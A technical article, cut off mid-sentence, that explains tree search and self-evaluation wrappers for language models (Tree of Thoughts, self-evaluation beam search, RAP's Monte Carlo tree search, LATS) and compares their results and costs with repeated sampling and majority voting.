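# Tree search and self-evaluation around language models: what they add to sampling, and what sets their goal

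## What sampling and searching mean for a language model

Tree search around a language model solves a problem one step at a time. An ordinary computer program, the wrapper, has the model write several possible next steps. A model then scores how promising each partial solution looks, and the wrapper uses the scores to decide which ones to extend. When the same model does both jobs under different prompts, the scoring is called self-evaluation. Yao, Yu and colleagues built one such wrapper in *Tree of Thoughts* (2023). A much simpler alternative is to run the model many times from the beginning and pick one of the answers. Comparing the two methods requires some terms from the probability theory of language models and from 1950s research on problem solving.

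### A distribution over continuations

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the next one. A program picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text until some stopping condition holds. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is therefore a product of next-token probabilities:

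$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens already written. This is the definition that Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues (2024), in *From Decoding to Meta-Generation*, use in their survey of ways to generate text, and it makes the model a probability distribution over all possible continuations of a prompt. Each run draws one continuation. Two runs on the same question can give different answers, and that variation is all that repeated sampling has to work with. Note also that the loop only moves forward: a bad early token stays in the text, and every later probability depends on it.

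Temperature controls how much the runs vary. The model outputs a score for each token, and the program divides the scores by the temperature $\tau$ before turning them into probabilities. This raises each probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose only two tokens are possible, with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 at $\tau = 1$. The more likely token's probability rises to about 0.94 at $\tau = 0.5$ and falls to about 0.67 at $\tau = 2$. As $\tau$ approaches zero, the program always takes the most likely token, so every run gives the same answer.

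The prompt is the text that the model continues. It contains the question, usually with instructions and sometimes with worked examples. Changing the prompt changes the distribution of possible continuations but not the model, so the same model can propose steps under one prompt and grade them under another.

Chain-of-thought prompting has the model write intermediate steps before its answer. The program first draws the steps $z$ from $p(z \mid x)$ and then the answer $y$ from $p(y \mid x, z)$. Asked for 17 × 24, a model might write that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, which makes 408 much easier to predict than it would have been straight after the question. An error in the first product carries forward just as easily. The model writes the steps as one continuous text, and, as Yao and colleagues point out, the method doesn't specify whether a step is a phrase, a sentence or a paragraph.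 A search wrapper has to specify this because it works with individual steps.

### Drawing many answers

Repeated sampling means drawing many complete answers to one question, each independent of the others. If a single run gives the right answer with probability $p$, then $k$ runs all miss it with probability $(1-p)^k$, so the right answer turns up at least once with probability

$$1 - (1-p)^k.$$

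If the model gives an answer with probability 0.02, one run will probably miss it. In 100 runs, the answer appears at least once with probability $1 - 0.98^{100}$, or about 0.87, and every further 34 runs or so halve the remaining chance of a miss. An answer a hundred times rarer, with probability 0.0002, has only about a 2% chance of appearing in 100 runs and needs about 10,000 runs to have roughly the same chance as the first.

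Coverage is the share of problems in a set for which at least one sampled answer is right. It also goes by the name pass@k, where $k$ is the number of samples. According to *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025), the measure goes back to HumanEval, a benchmark of programming problems. In practice researchers don't know $p$, so they draw $N$ answers to each problem, count the number $C$ that are right, and work out what fraction of all possible groups of $k$ answers would contain at least one right one:

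$$1 - \binom{N-C}{k} \Big/ \binom{N}{k}$$

If 2 of 10 answers are right, 56 of the 120 possible groups of three contain no right answer, so the estimate of pass@3 is 64/120, or 0.53. Coverage is the average of this estimate over the problems.

*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) gives the simpler formula as the definition of pass@k for one problem, and it is exact when the samples are independent. If $p is instead a model's average success rate over a benchmark, the formula overestimates coverage when problems differ in difficulty. Suppose the model solves half the problems with probability 0.04 and never solves the other half. The average is still 0.02, so the formula gives 87% coverage at 100 samples, but actual coverage is about 49%. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) contains the general result that a curve computed from an average is an upper bound on coverage.

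Measured coverage can fall far below what the formula predicts from an average success rate. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, sampled up to 10,000 answers per problem on several sets of mathematics and programming problems. On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, the small model Gemma-2B had a success rate of 0.02% with one sample. If every problem had that success rate, the formula would predict coverage of about 86% at 10,000 samples. Measured coverage was 7.1%, which is more than 300 times the one-sample rate but still leaves most of the problems unsolved. Models from the Pythia family solved none of the CodeContests problems with the same number of samples.

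Brown and colleagues observe that a model that gives every sequence of tokens a non-zero probability will reach full coverage with unlimited samples. So the claim that search finds solutions that sampling "cannot" find only makes sense relative to a budget.

### Picking one of them

Coverage counts a problem as solved if the right answer is anywhere among the sampled answers. A person or program still has to pick it out. Tests can often do this in programming, and a proof checker can do it for formal proofs. These are goal tests, which check whether a finished solution meets the goal. With a reliable goal test, the actual success rate equals coverage.

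Without one, the simplest rule is majority voting, also known as self-consistency. The program samples many chains of thought, ignores the reasoning, and returns the most frequent final answer. This requires answers that can match exactly, such as numbers or multiple-choice options, so it doesn't work for essays. It also favours the model's most frequent answer even when that answer is wrong. In the example above, the right answer has probability 0.02, so it turns up about twice in 100 samples. If some wrong answer has probability 0.10, it turns up about ten times and wins the vote, and drawing more samples makes that result more certain.

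Best-of-N replaces the vote with an evaluator. The program draws $N$ complete answers, the evaluator scores each one, and the program keeps the answer with the highest score. The evaluator might be a separate model trained to predict correctness, or the same model prompted for a grade. The program can now select a correct answer that appears only rarely, provided the evaluator scores it highest. But a larger $N$ also creates more chances for a scoring mistake, and Welleck and colleagues describe how best-of-N can return a poor answer that scores well because of a flaw in the evaluator. Weighted majority voting combines the two rules by weighting each vote by its answer's score.

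Another measurement by Brown and colleagues, on a set of mathematics word problems called MATH, shows how much the choice of answer matters. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct sample, rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.44% with 10,000. Over the same range, selecting an answer by majority voting or with a trained scoring model improved results at most from 40.50% to 41.41%. The model produced correct answers to nearly every problem, but the selection methods failed to find them for most problems. A search wrapper needs good judgement earlier than best-of-N does, while the work is still unfinished.

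### The vocabulary of search

A small puzzle can introduce the classical terms. The player starts with the number 1 and tries to reach 11, and each move either doubles the number or adds 3.

A state is a situation the solver can be in, here the current number and the moves that led to it. An operator is a move that turns one state into another; this puzzle has two. The goal test checks whether the number is 11. A search tree shows every state with its possible successors below it. Here the tree has 1 at the top, then 2 and 4, then 4 and 5 under the 2, and 8 and 7 under the 4. With $B$ operators available at each state, the tree has $B^D$ states at depth $D$, which is eight at depth 3 in this puzzle and too many to examine in most real problems. A search algorithm is a rule for choosing which state to extend next.

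Breadth-first search tries everything one move from the start, then everything two moves away, and so on, so no solution is shorter than the first one it finds. If it tries doubling before adding, 11 is the twelfth number it writes down, reached by the route 1, 4, 8, 11.

Depth-first search follows one line of moves until it fails, then backs up to the last state with an untried move. Both operators only make numbers larger, so any number above 11 is a dead end. If the search tries doubling first, it goes 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, backs up to 8, adds 3 and reaches 11. This generates five new numbers, but the solution takes four moves when three would be enough. Trying addition first would have generated eight numbers. The search's performance therefore depends a lot on which move it tries first.

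Neither method uses any information about how close a state is to the goal. A heuristic is a rule of thumb that provides this information, and here it can be the distance from 11. Best-first search always extends the state that looks closest to the goal, wherever it is in the tree. It produces 2 and 4 from 1, then extends 4 because it is closer to 11. It produces 8 and 7 from 4, then extends 8. It produces 16 and 11 from 8, which completes a shortest solution after generating six numbers.

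Heuristics can also mislead. If the goal changes to 10 and the heuristic measures distance from 10, best-first search again picks 8 over 7, but both moves from 8 overshoot. The search loses little, because it has kept 7 on its list of states still to extend, and adding 3 to 7 gives 10. If it had discarded 7 to save memory, it would have had to return to the unpromising 2. Only the target number changed between the two searches. The goal test and the heuristic both used the new number without further work, and the operators and the algorithm stayed the same.

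These ideas come from the work of Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon. *In Pursuit of Mind* (Laird and Rosenbloom, 1992) traces states, operators and heuristics to the trio's Logic Theorist, which produced its first proof in August 1956. That program also used a rudimentary form of best-first search, according to Newell and Simon's Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1975). All of its methods were specific to propositional logic. The General Problem Solver, of about 1957, was their attempt to make the same techniques work across many domains in a single system. Textbooks usually credit the ideas to this later program, which Newell and Simon described in *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* (December 1958). It combined a modified depth-first search with means-ends analysis, which compares the current state with the goal and picks an operator that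 reduces the difference.

### Judging whole answers or partial ones

In that lecture Newell and Simon describe a problem as a test for solutions together with a generator of candidates, and they contrast two generators for solving $AX + B = CX + D$. One produces numbers and substitutes each into the equation to see whether it works, without using an almost-right guess to improve the next one. The other subtracts $CX$ from both sides, then subtracts $B$, then divides by $A - C$, choosing each step based on what still separates the equation from the form "$X$ = something".

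Sampling and searching with a language model differ in the same way. Repeated sampling judges only complete answers. If the first line of a solution contains a fatal mistake, the model still writes the rest before a vote or an evaluator can reject it. Search judges partial solutions, so it can drop the bad first line at once and use the remaining computation on a better one. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts a single chain of thought, which has little chance to recover from an early error, with a search that maintains a frontier of partial solutions. In the number puzzle, a sampler that chose its three moves by coin toss would reach 11 in one attempt out of eight, and so would write about 24 numbers on average, compared with six for best-first search.

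That comparison overstates the advantage of search in two ways. Subtracting a number from 11 takes almost no computation, whereas scoring a partial solution with a language model means running the model again, perhaps several times, and a fair test has to count those runs. Distance from 11 also happened to be a good guide. Newell and Simon insist that search needs such a guide, because if solutions are scattered at random among the candidates, no search method can do better than chance. A partial solution has to reveal some pattern, and the program has to be able to detect that pattern and act on it. It has to be tested by experiment whether a language model can do this for a half-written mathematical argument in English.

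In the puzzle, one number determined both what counted as success and which states looked promising. In a search wrapper, the evaluator's written instructions are supposed to determine both. General-purpose search is a process that accepts a goal from a wide class and returns a plan that serves it, so a wrapper would qualify only if its search followed whatever goal the instructions described.

The first question is whether a search wrapper finds solutions that repeated sampling from the same model, with the same compute, would not. The second is whether rewriting the evaluator's instructions is enough to give the search a new goal.

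## How Tree of Thoughts works

Yao and colleagues built Tree of Thoughts in 2023 as a wrapper around GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. It involves no training and changes only what the model is asked and how the program uses the replies. Anyone who applies it to a new kind of problem has to choose how much text counts as one step, how the model proposes steps, how it scores the results, and in what order the program explores the tree.

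### The four choices

A step should be small enough for the model to write several different ones, and large enough for an evaluator to tell whether it helps. A single token is usually too small to judge. Yao and colleagues used a line of arithmetic as the step in a number puzzle, a single word in crosswords, and a whole plan in a writing task. A partial solution, which they call a state, is the problem $x$ followed by the steps so far:

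$$s = [x, z_1, \dots, z_i]$$

The model can propose steps in two ways. With independent sampling, the program runs the same prompt several times from the same state and gets one step from each run. This works for plans because two runs rarely produce the same one, but they might easily produce the same line of arithmetic, wasting a run. A propose prompt instead has the model list possible next steps in a single run. Repeats are less likely because the model generates each step with the earlier ones in its context.

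Scoring also comes in two forms. The program can prompt the evaluator to give each state its own label or number, which lets it compare states from different branches or set a threshold. Or it can prompt the evaluator to pick the most promising of several candidates, repeat this a few times and count the votes. Voting suits qualities such as the coherence of a passage, which are easier to compare than to grade.

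The last choice is the search order. Yao and colleagues used a breadth-first search for the number puzzle and the writing task, and a depth-first search for crosswords. In the breadth-first version, every partial solution grows by one step per round:

```
kept = [the problem, with no steps yet]
repeat once for each step of the solution:
    candidates = []
    for each state s in kept:
        for each step in PROPOSE(s):          # model
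            add (s + step) to candidates
    for each c in candidates:
        score[c] = EVALUATE(c)                # model
    kept = the b candidates with the highest scores
return kept
```

Unlike classical breadth-first search, the version in Tree of Thoughts keeps only the best $b$ states at each depth, where $b$ is the breadth. This makes it a form of beam search.

In the depth-first version, a low score from the evaluator also makes the program back up:

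```
explore(s):
    for each step in PROPOSE(s), best first:  # model
        c = s + step
        record c
        if EVALUATE(c) is above a threshold:  # model
            explore(c)
```

The search stops when it reaches a limit on the total number of states. In both versions, the model only proposes and evaluates candidates. Ordinary code builds each prompt, reads the reply, sorts the candidates and stores the tree. The model never receives the tree itself, and each call starts afresh with only the text the program puts into the prompt.

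### A game of 24, step by step

In Game of 24, the player combines four numbers with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division to make 24, using each number exactly once. A solution takes three operations. Two numbers give at most six results, counting both orders of subtraction and division, so there are at most 36 × 18 × 6 = 3,888 sequences of operations. An ordinary program could try them all almost instantly, but the puzzle is a useful test because GPT-4 was bad at it.

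The trace below uses the game with input 4 9 10 13. Yao (2023) published the prompts and code in *tree of thought llm*, and the prompts include this game as a worked example. The trace therefore illustrates the mechanics but is not evidence of the model's skill.

The program first sends the propose prompt, which contains one worked example (the numbers 2 8 8 14 with eight possible next steps) followed by the new numbers. The prompt doesn't mention 24, which matters to anyone who wants to change the target. Suppose the model replies with six lines, each ending in a list of the numbers left.

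The program then sends each list of remaining numbers to the evaluator, which is GPT-4 again under a different prompt. That prompt asks whether the numbers can reach 24 and gives eight worked examples. The evaluator sees neither the original four numbers nor the step that produced the list. It tries a few combinations in writing and finishes with a verdict of "sure", "likely" or "impossible". (The paper has "maybe" where the code has "likely".) The program draws three verdicts for each list and adds them up, with 20 points for "sure", 1 for "likely" and 0.001 for "impossible". If all three verdicts agree each time, the first round might look like this:

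| Proposed step | Numbers left | Verdict | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 − 4 = 6 | 6 9 13 | sure | 60 |
| 13 − 10 = 3 | 3 4 9 | sure | 60 |
| 13 − 9 = 4 | 4 4 10 | sure | 60 |
| 9 − 4 = 5 | 5 10 13 | likely | 3 |
| 4 + 9 = 13 | 10 13 13 | impossible | 0.003 |
| 4 × 9 = 36 | 10 13 36 | impossible | 0.003 |

With a breadth of 5, the program keeps the first five rows. One of them has the verdict "impossible" but is kept because no better row was left to fill the fifth place. The program prunes by rank in this task, so no verdict rules a state out. With a breadth of 1, it would keep only the first row.

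In the second round, the model proposes steps from each kept state. From 6 9 13 it might propose 13 − 6 = 7, which leaves 7 and 9. Those numbers can't make 24, so the evaluator should reject them. The model might also propose 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4 and 6, and the evaluator can confirm that these make 24 by multiplying them. The third round produces 4 × 6 = 24. When 24 is the only number left, the program sends a different prompt asking the model to combine the three equations into one expression, (10 − 4) × (13 − 9) = 24. In another call, the model judges whether this expression is correct, and the program ranks the final candidates by that judgement.

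The real goal test runs only after the search has ended, so the search never uses it. The test code extracts the numbers from the expression, checks that they match the original four, and computes the value with a mathematics library.

The model does some bookkeeping that code could have done better. It writes the list of remaining numbers, and the program copies the list without checking it. If the model wrote 10 − 4 = 7, the search would continue from 7, and the program wouldn't catch the mistake until the final test.

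The verdicts are also rougher than the three labels suggest. One worked example in the evaluator's prompt rates 5 6 6 "likely", with the comment that 24 is out of reach for now. But 5 × 6 − 6 is 24, and the repository's own sample solution to 4 5 6 10 reaches 24 from those same three numbers. Another example rates 5 7 8 "likely" too, though no combination of those numbers makes 24. So "likely" means only that a few quick attempts failed. The scoring also gives optimistic verdicts more weight, so one "sure" and two "impossible" verdicts total 20.002, while three "likely" verdicts total 3.

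### Results on Game of 24

Yao and colleagues took their games from a website that ranks 1,362 games by how long people take to solve them. They tested on the 100 games ranked 901 to 1,000, which are fairly hard. For comparison, they sampled 100 chains of thought per game from GPT-4, using a prompt with five worked examples.

| Method | Games solved |
|---|---|
| One chain of thought (average over 100) | 4% |
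| Majority vote over 100 chains | 9% |
| Best of 100 chains | 49% |
| Tree, breadth 1 | 45% |
| Tree, breadth 5 | 74% |

"Best of 100" here means that at least one of the 100 chains was right, so the 49% is coverage. It is far below the 98% that the formula predicts from the 4% average.

About 60% of the single chains had already failed after the first equation, because the three remaining numbers could no longer make 24. This fits the argument for judging partial solutions.

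The paper's headline jump from 4% to 74% compares the success rate of a single attempt with that of a tree search at breadth 5, which makes dozens of model calls. The search also finishes with five candidates, so its success rate depends on whether a game counts as solved when any one of the five is right.

The published code doesn't show which scoring rule produced the 74%. The script tests all five final candidates in each game and prints two totals, one based on the average share of correct candidates and one on the number of games with at least one correct candidate. It doesn't mark either as the main result. The paper's pseudocode instead returns a single answer from the highest-scored state. The original experiment also ran in a notebook rather than this script, as Princeton NLP's *Official Repo of Tree of Thoughts (ToT)* explains. The log in the repository comes from a later run, which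 scored 69%. The maintainers attribute the difference to randomness in GPT-4's output, and a five-point change between runs of 100 games is unsurprising.

If one correct candidate out of five was enough, then the 74% is also a coverage figure and should be compared with the 49% for the best of 100 chains. The tree would still have found more solutions with five final candidates than sampling did with 100, but the gap would be 25 points rather than 70. This comparison also assumes a reliable goal test. Game of 24 has one, but elsewhere a user would have to rely on the evaluator's ranking of the five candidates, and the script doesn't report how often the top-ranked one was right.

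At breadth 1 there is only one final candidate, so every way of counting gives 45%, and the model chooses that candidate without any outside check. Majority voting, the closest sampling method, also needs no checker and solved 9%. Of the two results, the one at breadth 1 is clearer evidence that self-evaluation can guide a search, but it comes from a puzzle in which the evaluator can often tell whether a state can lead to a solution by trying a few sums.

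### What the search cost

Tree search at breadth 5 outperformed sampling 100 chains of thought and generated fewer tokens per game, about 5,500 compared with about 6,700. But it cost more, at \$0.74 per game compared with \$0.47, because the price also includes the prompts that the model reads.

The paper's count of 1,400 prompt tokens for the tree is probably wrong. The code prices GPT-4 at \$0.06 per thousand generated tokens and \$0.03 per thousand prompt tokens. At those prices, the token counts for the 100 chains, including 2,200 prompt tokens, give the reported \$0.47, but the counts for the tree give \$0.37, half the reported \$0.74. The scoring prompt alone is several hundred tokens long, and the program sends it once for each new candidate, so 1,400 tokens would hardly cover the first round. About 14,000 prompt tokens would bring the total to \$0.75, so the most likely explanation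 is that the token count has a misplaced decimal point and the reported cost is roughly right.

Yao and colleagues sampled 100 chains per game, but \$0.74 would have bought about 157. Coverage rose from 4% with one chain to 49% with 100, an average of about seven points per doubling. If coverage kept rising at that rate, the extra chains would add four or five points, leaving most of the 25-point gap. So Tree of Thoughts' advantage on this puzzle doesn't seem to come only from a bigger budget, though later studies were the ones to compare the two methods at equal cost on a wider range of problems.

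Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, estimate that Tree of Thoughts costs about 100 times as much to run as the unassisted model. This is in line with the token counts, since the tree generates about 82 times as many tokens as a single chain, which is about 67 tokens long. Davidson and colleagues also tried to express each technique's benefit as the extra training compute that would have produced the same improvement, but they found too little data to make an estimate for Tree of Thoughts.

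### Crosswords and the cost of bad pruning

The crossword experiment used 20 puzzles, each a five-by-five letter grid with ten clues. The program prompts GPT-4 several times for words that might fit the open clues, with a confidence label for each word from "certain" to "low". It converts the labels to numbers, adds up each word's numbers across the replies, and tries the highest-scoring word first. Code rejects any word that would change a letter already on the grid.

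The evaluator judges whether a partly filled clue can still be completed. For every clue with at least two letters in place, the program prompts the model to judge whether a word with that meaning could fit, and the model answers "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". A single "impossible" ends the branch and the program backtracks, whereas in Game of 24 the same verdict only lowers a state's rank. The program tries at most three words from each state, stops after 100 states, and returns the deepest grid it reached.

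The search solved 4 of the 20 puzzles and got 60% of the words right. Chain-of-thought prompting got about 16% of the words right and almost never solved a puzzle. Yao and colleagues then removed parts of the search to see which ones mattered.

| Version | Words right | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Full search | 60% | 4 of 20 |
| Without pruning | 41.5% | 1 of 20 |
| Without backtracking | 20% | 1 of 20 |
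| Full search, best grid picked with the answer key | 67.5% | 7 of 20 |

The version without backtracking kept filling in the most promising word for up to 20 steps and could overwrite earlier words. It did little better than a chain of thought, which suggests that most of the gain came from backtracking.

The last row shows how much the program's way of choosing an answer hurt its results. The search reached the correct grid in seven puzzles, but the program returned it in only four because it picks the deepest grid, which isn't always the best one.

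Pruning had a more mixed effect than the table suggests. The run without it reached the correct grid in four puzzles, although it returned only one of those grids. The full search had failed to solve three of the four within its 100 states. In some cases the evaluator labelled a word "impossible" when the whole grid was correct. The puzzles contain many rare and obsolete words, some of which GPT-4 didn't recognise. Yao and colleagues give the example of "agend", an old form of "agendum", which the model treated as a misspelling of "agenda". The test set also contains "scise", meaning to cut, and "kesar", for the Kaiser.

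An error like this is worse in a tree search than in best-of-N, where a mistaken score loses only one finished answer. When the search wrongly rejects a half-filled grid, it also loses every grid it could have built from that one. Rejecting grids still helped on average, because the search was limited to 100 states and gained more from leaving bad branches early than it lost by abandoning good ones.

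### Swapping the models, and easier problems

The proposer and the evaluator can be different models. Yao and colleagues ran Game of 24 with GPT-4 in one role and GPT-3.5, its cheaper and weaker predecessor, in the other.

| Proposer | Evaluator | Games solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 74% |
| GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | 64% |
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | 31% |
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 19% |

Using a weaker evaluator lowered the score by ten points, and using a weaker proposer lowered it by 43. Yao and colleagues concluded that proposing steps was the bottleneck in this game. That makes sense, because the evaluator mostly has to try a few sums on two or three small numbers. But in the crosswords, the evaluator's mistakes kept the search from solving puzzles it could have solved. So the mixed runs don't support a general rule that a weaker evaluator is good enough.

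The writing task is the only one of the three without a right answer. The model is given four random sentences and has to write four paragraphs, each ending with one of them. The wrapper samples five plans and has the model vote five times to choose one, then does the same with five passages written from that plan. GPT-4 graded the results for coherence on a scale of 1 to 10, giving the tree an average of 7.56 and chain of thought 6.93. Since GPT-4 had also written the passages and chosen among them, its grades are weak evidence by themselves. Some of the authors therefore compared 100 pairs of passages without knowing which method had produced which. They preferred the tree's passage in 41 pairs and the chain of thought's in 21, and found the rest about equally coherent.

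On more ordinary questions, the gains were small. Yao and colleagues tested a simple two-stage tree on 100 school-level math word problems from GSM8K. GPT-4 generated five solution strategies and voted on them, then wrote five full solutions and voted again. The tree solved 90% of the problems, compared with 86% for chain of thought. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that need several facts, the scores were 83% and 82%. With 100 questions per set, differences this small could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 already solved most of these problems in one attempt, which left little room for improvement.

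The search loop in Tree of Thoughts is general, but people have to write everything that fits it to a particular puzzle. According to Princeton NLP, a user applying the method to a new task has to write a task class in Python, prepare task files and prompts, and choose the methods of proposing and scoring thoughts. For Game of 24, the class in Yao's code contains the number of steps, the rule for extracting the remaining numbers from the model's reply, the points for each verdict, and the final test.

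## Beam search and Monte Carlo tree search over reasoning steps

Tree of Thoughts uses each score only once, to decide whether to keep a partial solution. Other wrappers carry scores forward along a path, or use the result of a finished attempt to update the scores of the steps that led to it. One recent design has no evaluator and ranks states by the probabilities the proposer gave them.

### Beam search with two scores

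*Self-Evaluation Guided Beam Search for Reasoning* (Xie, Kawaguchi and colleagues, 2023) combines two numbers from the same model, the probability $P$ of writing a step and a score $C$ for whether the step is correct. In the paper's mathematics experiments, the model writes its solution as a short Python program in which each line is a step, and an interpreter does the arithmetic.

To get $C$, the wrapper gives the model the question and the steps so far, with a multiple-choice prompt about whether the latest step is correct. It uses the probability of the "correct" option as the score instead of sampling a reply. One call therefore produces a graded score, whereas Tree of Thoughts samples three verdicts and adds them up. This method requires access to token probabilities. GPT-4's interface didn't provide them at the time, so the main experiments used Codex, an older OpenAI model for writing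 code.

The score of a partial solution with $T$ steps is

$$E = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(s^t \mid x, s^{1:t-1})^{\lambda} \; C(s^t)^{1-\lambda}$$

where $s^t$ is step $t$ and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two numbers. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the value in the experiments, each step contributes the square root of $P \times C$. Suppose the model writes one line with probability 0.5 but gives it a correctness score of only 0.2, and writes another with probability 0.2 and a correctness score of 0.8. The first line gets 0.32 and the second 0.40, so the less likely line ranks higher.

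Because the scores multiply, a doubtful early step lowers the score of everything built on it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a method that instead sums the log-probabilities of the steps and adds one weighted estimate of the whole partial solution from a trained value model. In that version, a low estimate at an early step has no effect later unless the newer estimates are also low.

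At each depth, the wrapper samples $n$ next steps from each of the $k$ partial solutions it has kept, for $nk$ candidates. It then draws $k$ of them at random without replacement, with probabilities proportional to $\exp(E/\tau)$, rather than keeping the best $k$. If it kept only one of the two lines above, it would pick the better one about 70% of the time at $\tau = 0.1$ and almost always at $\tau = 0.01$. The randomness makes the kept solutions more varied, which helps when the program takes a majority vote at the end.

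On GSM8K, Codex solved 72.0% of the problems with a single program and 80.2% with a beam search that returned a single solution. Ranking by correctness scores alone gave 74.5%. Ranking by probabilities alone gave 77.1%, so more than half of the improvement was available without self-evaluation.

The search also used more tokens, about 27,700 per problem, while majority voting over complete programs scored 80.4% with about 7,400. Many of the search's tokens came from sampling 16 candidates for every step. In a fairer comparison, Xie and colleagues cut this to two and switched to Llama-2 13B, a small open model from Meta. The search then solved 46.1% of GSM8K with 12,600 tokens per problem, and majority voting solved 41.8% with 13,900.

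On two sets of commonsense questions, the search scored 0.4 points below majority voting with similar compute. Xie and colleagues suggest that these questions take few steps, so there is less accumulated error to prevent. Their Codex results on GSM8K fit this explanation, with a gain of 5.5 points on the problems with the shortest solutions and 9.8 on those with the longest. But the evaluator may be an equally important cause. Its scores for right and wrong answers differed clearly in arithmetic but were almost the same on commonsense questions, so they were of little use in guiding the search there.

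### One iteration of Monte Carlo tree search

Beam search never returns to a candidate it has dropped. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) keeps the whole tree and uses the results of earlier attempts to decide where to go next. *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* (Hao, Gu and colleagues, 2023) applied MCTS to language models in a wrapper called Reasoning via Planning (RAP). Each iteration of the search has four phases.

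In the selection phase, the program starts at the root and moves down the tree. At each level it picks the child with the highest value of

$$Q(\text{child}) + w\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(\text{parent})}{N(\text{child})}}$$

where $Q$ is the child's average reward so far, $N$ counts visits, and $w$ sets how much the search favours children it has rarely tried. Suppose $w = 1$ and the program has visited a state ten times, continuing to child A seven times and to child B three times. A has an average reward of 0.7 and B has 0.5. The rule gives A a value of $0.7 + \sqrt{\ln 10 / 7}$, or about 1.27, and B a value of $0.5 + \sqrt{\ln 10 / 3}$, or about 1.38. The program therefore picks B, although A has done better so far. If this visit to B also earns 0.5, B's value falls to 1.27 while A's rises to 1.29, and the next visit goes to A. With $w$ below about 0.66, the program would have picked A straight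 away.

When selection reaches a state with no children, the expansion phase adds some. The model proposes several next steps, and RAP then prompts the same model to predict the state each step leads to. Hao and colleagues call the model in this role a world model. In a word problem, a step is a subquestion, such as how much money someone has in total, and the new state adds the answer.

The simulation phase continues from there to a finished solution. At each level the model again proposes several steps, and the program follows the one with the highest immediate reward, leaving out rewards that are expensive to compute. Finally, the back-up phase sends the rewards from this path back to every step on it. In the basic form of MCTS, each step's new average is

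$$V = \frac{V_{\text{old}}\,(N-1) + r}{N}$$

where $r$ is the result of the latest attempt and $N$ includes that attempt. If child B's fourth visit earned a reward of 1, its average would rise from 0.5 to 0.625. For word problems RAP uses a different rule, which averages the rewards along each continuation and keeps the highest average. A step with one excellent continuation and several bad ones then keeps a high value.

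After a fixed number of iterations, the program picks a solution from the tree. Hao and colleagues found that returning the path with the highest reward often worked best. When a problem needs only a final answer, the program can also combine the answers from all the iterations.

### What the rules of a board game supply

MCTS is best known from programs that play Go. The rules of Go determine the legal moves, the position after each move, and the winner of a finished game. A program can therefore play from a position to the end of the game many times and average the actual wins and losses.

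Very little of this carries over to a half-written argument. Nobody can list every possible next sentence, so the tree contains only the few steps the model proposed. The model also predicts each new state, and its prediction may be wrong. A finished solution doesn't come with a result, so the reward usually has to be an estimate. More visits average out random variation in the estimates but not a consistent mistake. If the evaluator gives a flawed argument 0.9 every time, the average will still be 0.9 after a thousand visits.

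Budgets are also much smaller, since every new step needs a model call. Wei and colleagues list 16 to 128 simulated solutions per problem as typical in mathematics and logic. With so few simulations, trying every child once before comparing them would use up much of the budget, so RAP uses a quickly computed immediate reward as the value of an unvisited child.

Going back is easy with text, because the program only has to put the earlier text into a new prompt. Some wrappers treat each complete solution as a node, so that a move in the tree rewrites the whole solution. The back-up rule can also change with the task. Wei and colleagues recommend averages or sums for mathematics, the maximum for code, where one working program is enough, and the minimum for answers built from retrieved documents, where one weak part spoils the answer.

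### Where Reasoning via Planning gets its rewards

RAP can use four kinds of reward. Three come from the model: the probability of the proposed step, the share of sampled answers that agree on the resulting state, and the probability of "Yes" when a prompt asks whether the step is correct. The fourth is a rule that a programmer writes for the task.

Hao and colleagues tested the wrapper on Blocksworld, a planning puzzle in which the solver moves one block at a time until the stacks match a description. They used LLaMA-33B, an open model from Meta.

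| Method | 2-move problems | 4-move problems | 6-move problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chain of thought | 17% | 2% | 0% |
| At least one of 10 chains correct | 23% | 7% | 0% |
| RAP, 10 iterations | 100% | 86% | 26% |
| RAP, 20 iterations | 100% | 88% | 42% |

Ten chains take far less compute than ten iterations, but the performance gap is too wide for a few more samples to close. Part of the gap comes from help that RAP had and the chains didn't. RAP restricts each step to moves that are legal in the predicted state. Its reward also counts how many of the required stacking conditions hold in that state, and adds a very large bonus when all of them do. So the search has something close to a goal test while it runs, although it tests a state that the model predicted.

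In an ablation on Blocksworld, little of the result depended on self-evaluation. Step probabilities alone scored 46%, the goal comparison alone 21%, and self-evaluation alone 14%. The best pair, step probabilities and the goal comparison, scored 88%, and adding self-evaluation raised this to 91%. The Blocksworld result is therefore good evidence for tree search with a programmed measure of progress, but much weaker evidence for a model guiding its own search. Code also sets part of the goal, so rewriting an evaluator's instructions wouldn't be enough to change it.

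GSM8K had no such rule, and the reward combined the model's judgement of whether a subquestion was useful with the agreement among its sampled answers. RAP solved 48.6% of the problems with ten iterations, or 51.6% when it combined the answers from all ten, compared with 46.8% for majority voting over ten chains. But RAP needed many more model calls to gain these few points, because one iteration proposes and answers several subquestions at every new level, while a chain takes a single call.

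### Language Agent Tree Search

A search can get better information by acting and observing the results. *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models* (Zhou, Yan and colleagues, 2023) introduces LATS, a wrapper for models that use tools. A step can be a web search, a click in an online shop or a piece of code to run, and each state includes the result.

LATS uses the same selection rule as RAP. When it adds new children, the environment carries out each action first, and only then does the model score the state. The wrapper combines this score with a measure of how often the model sampled the same action:

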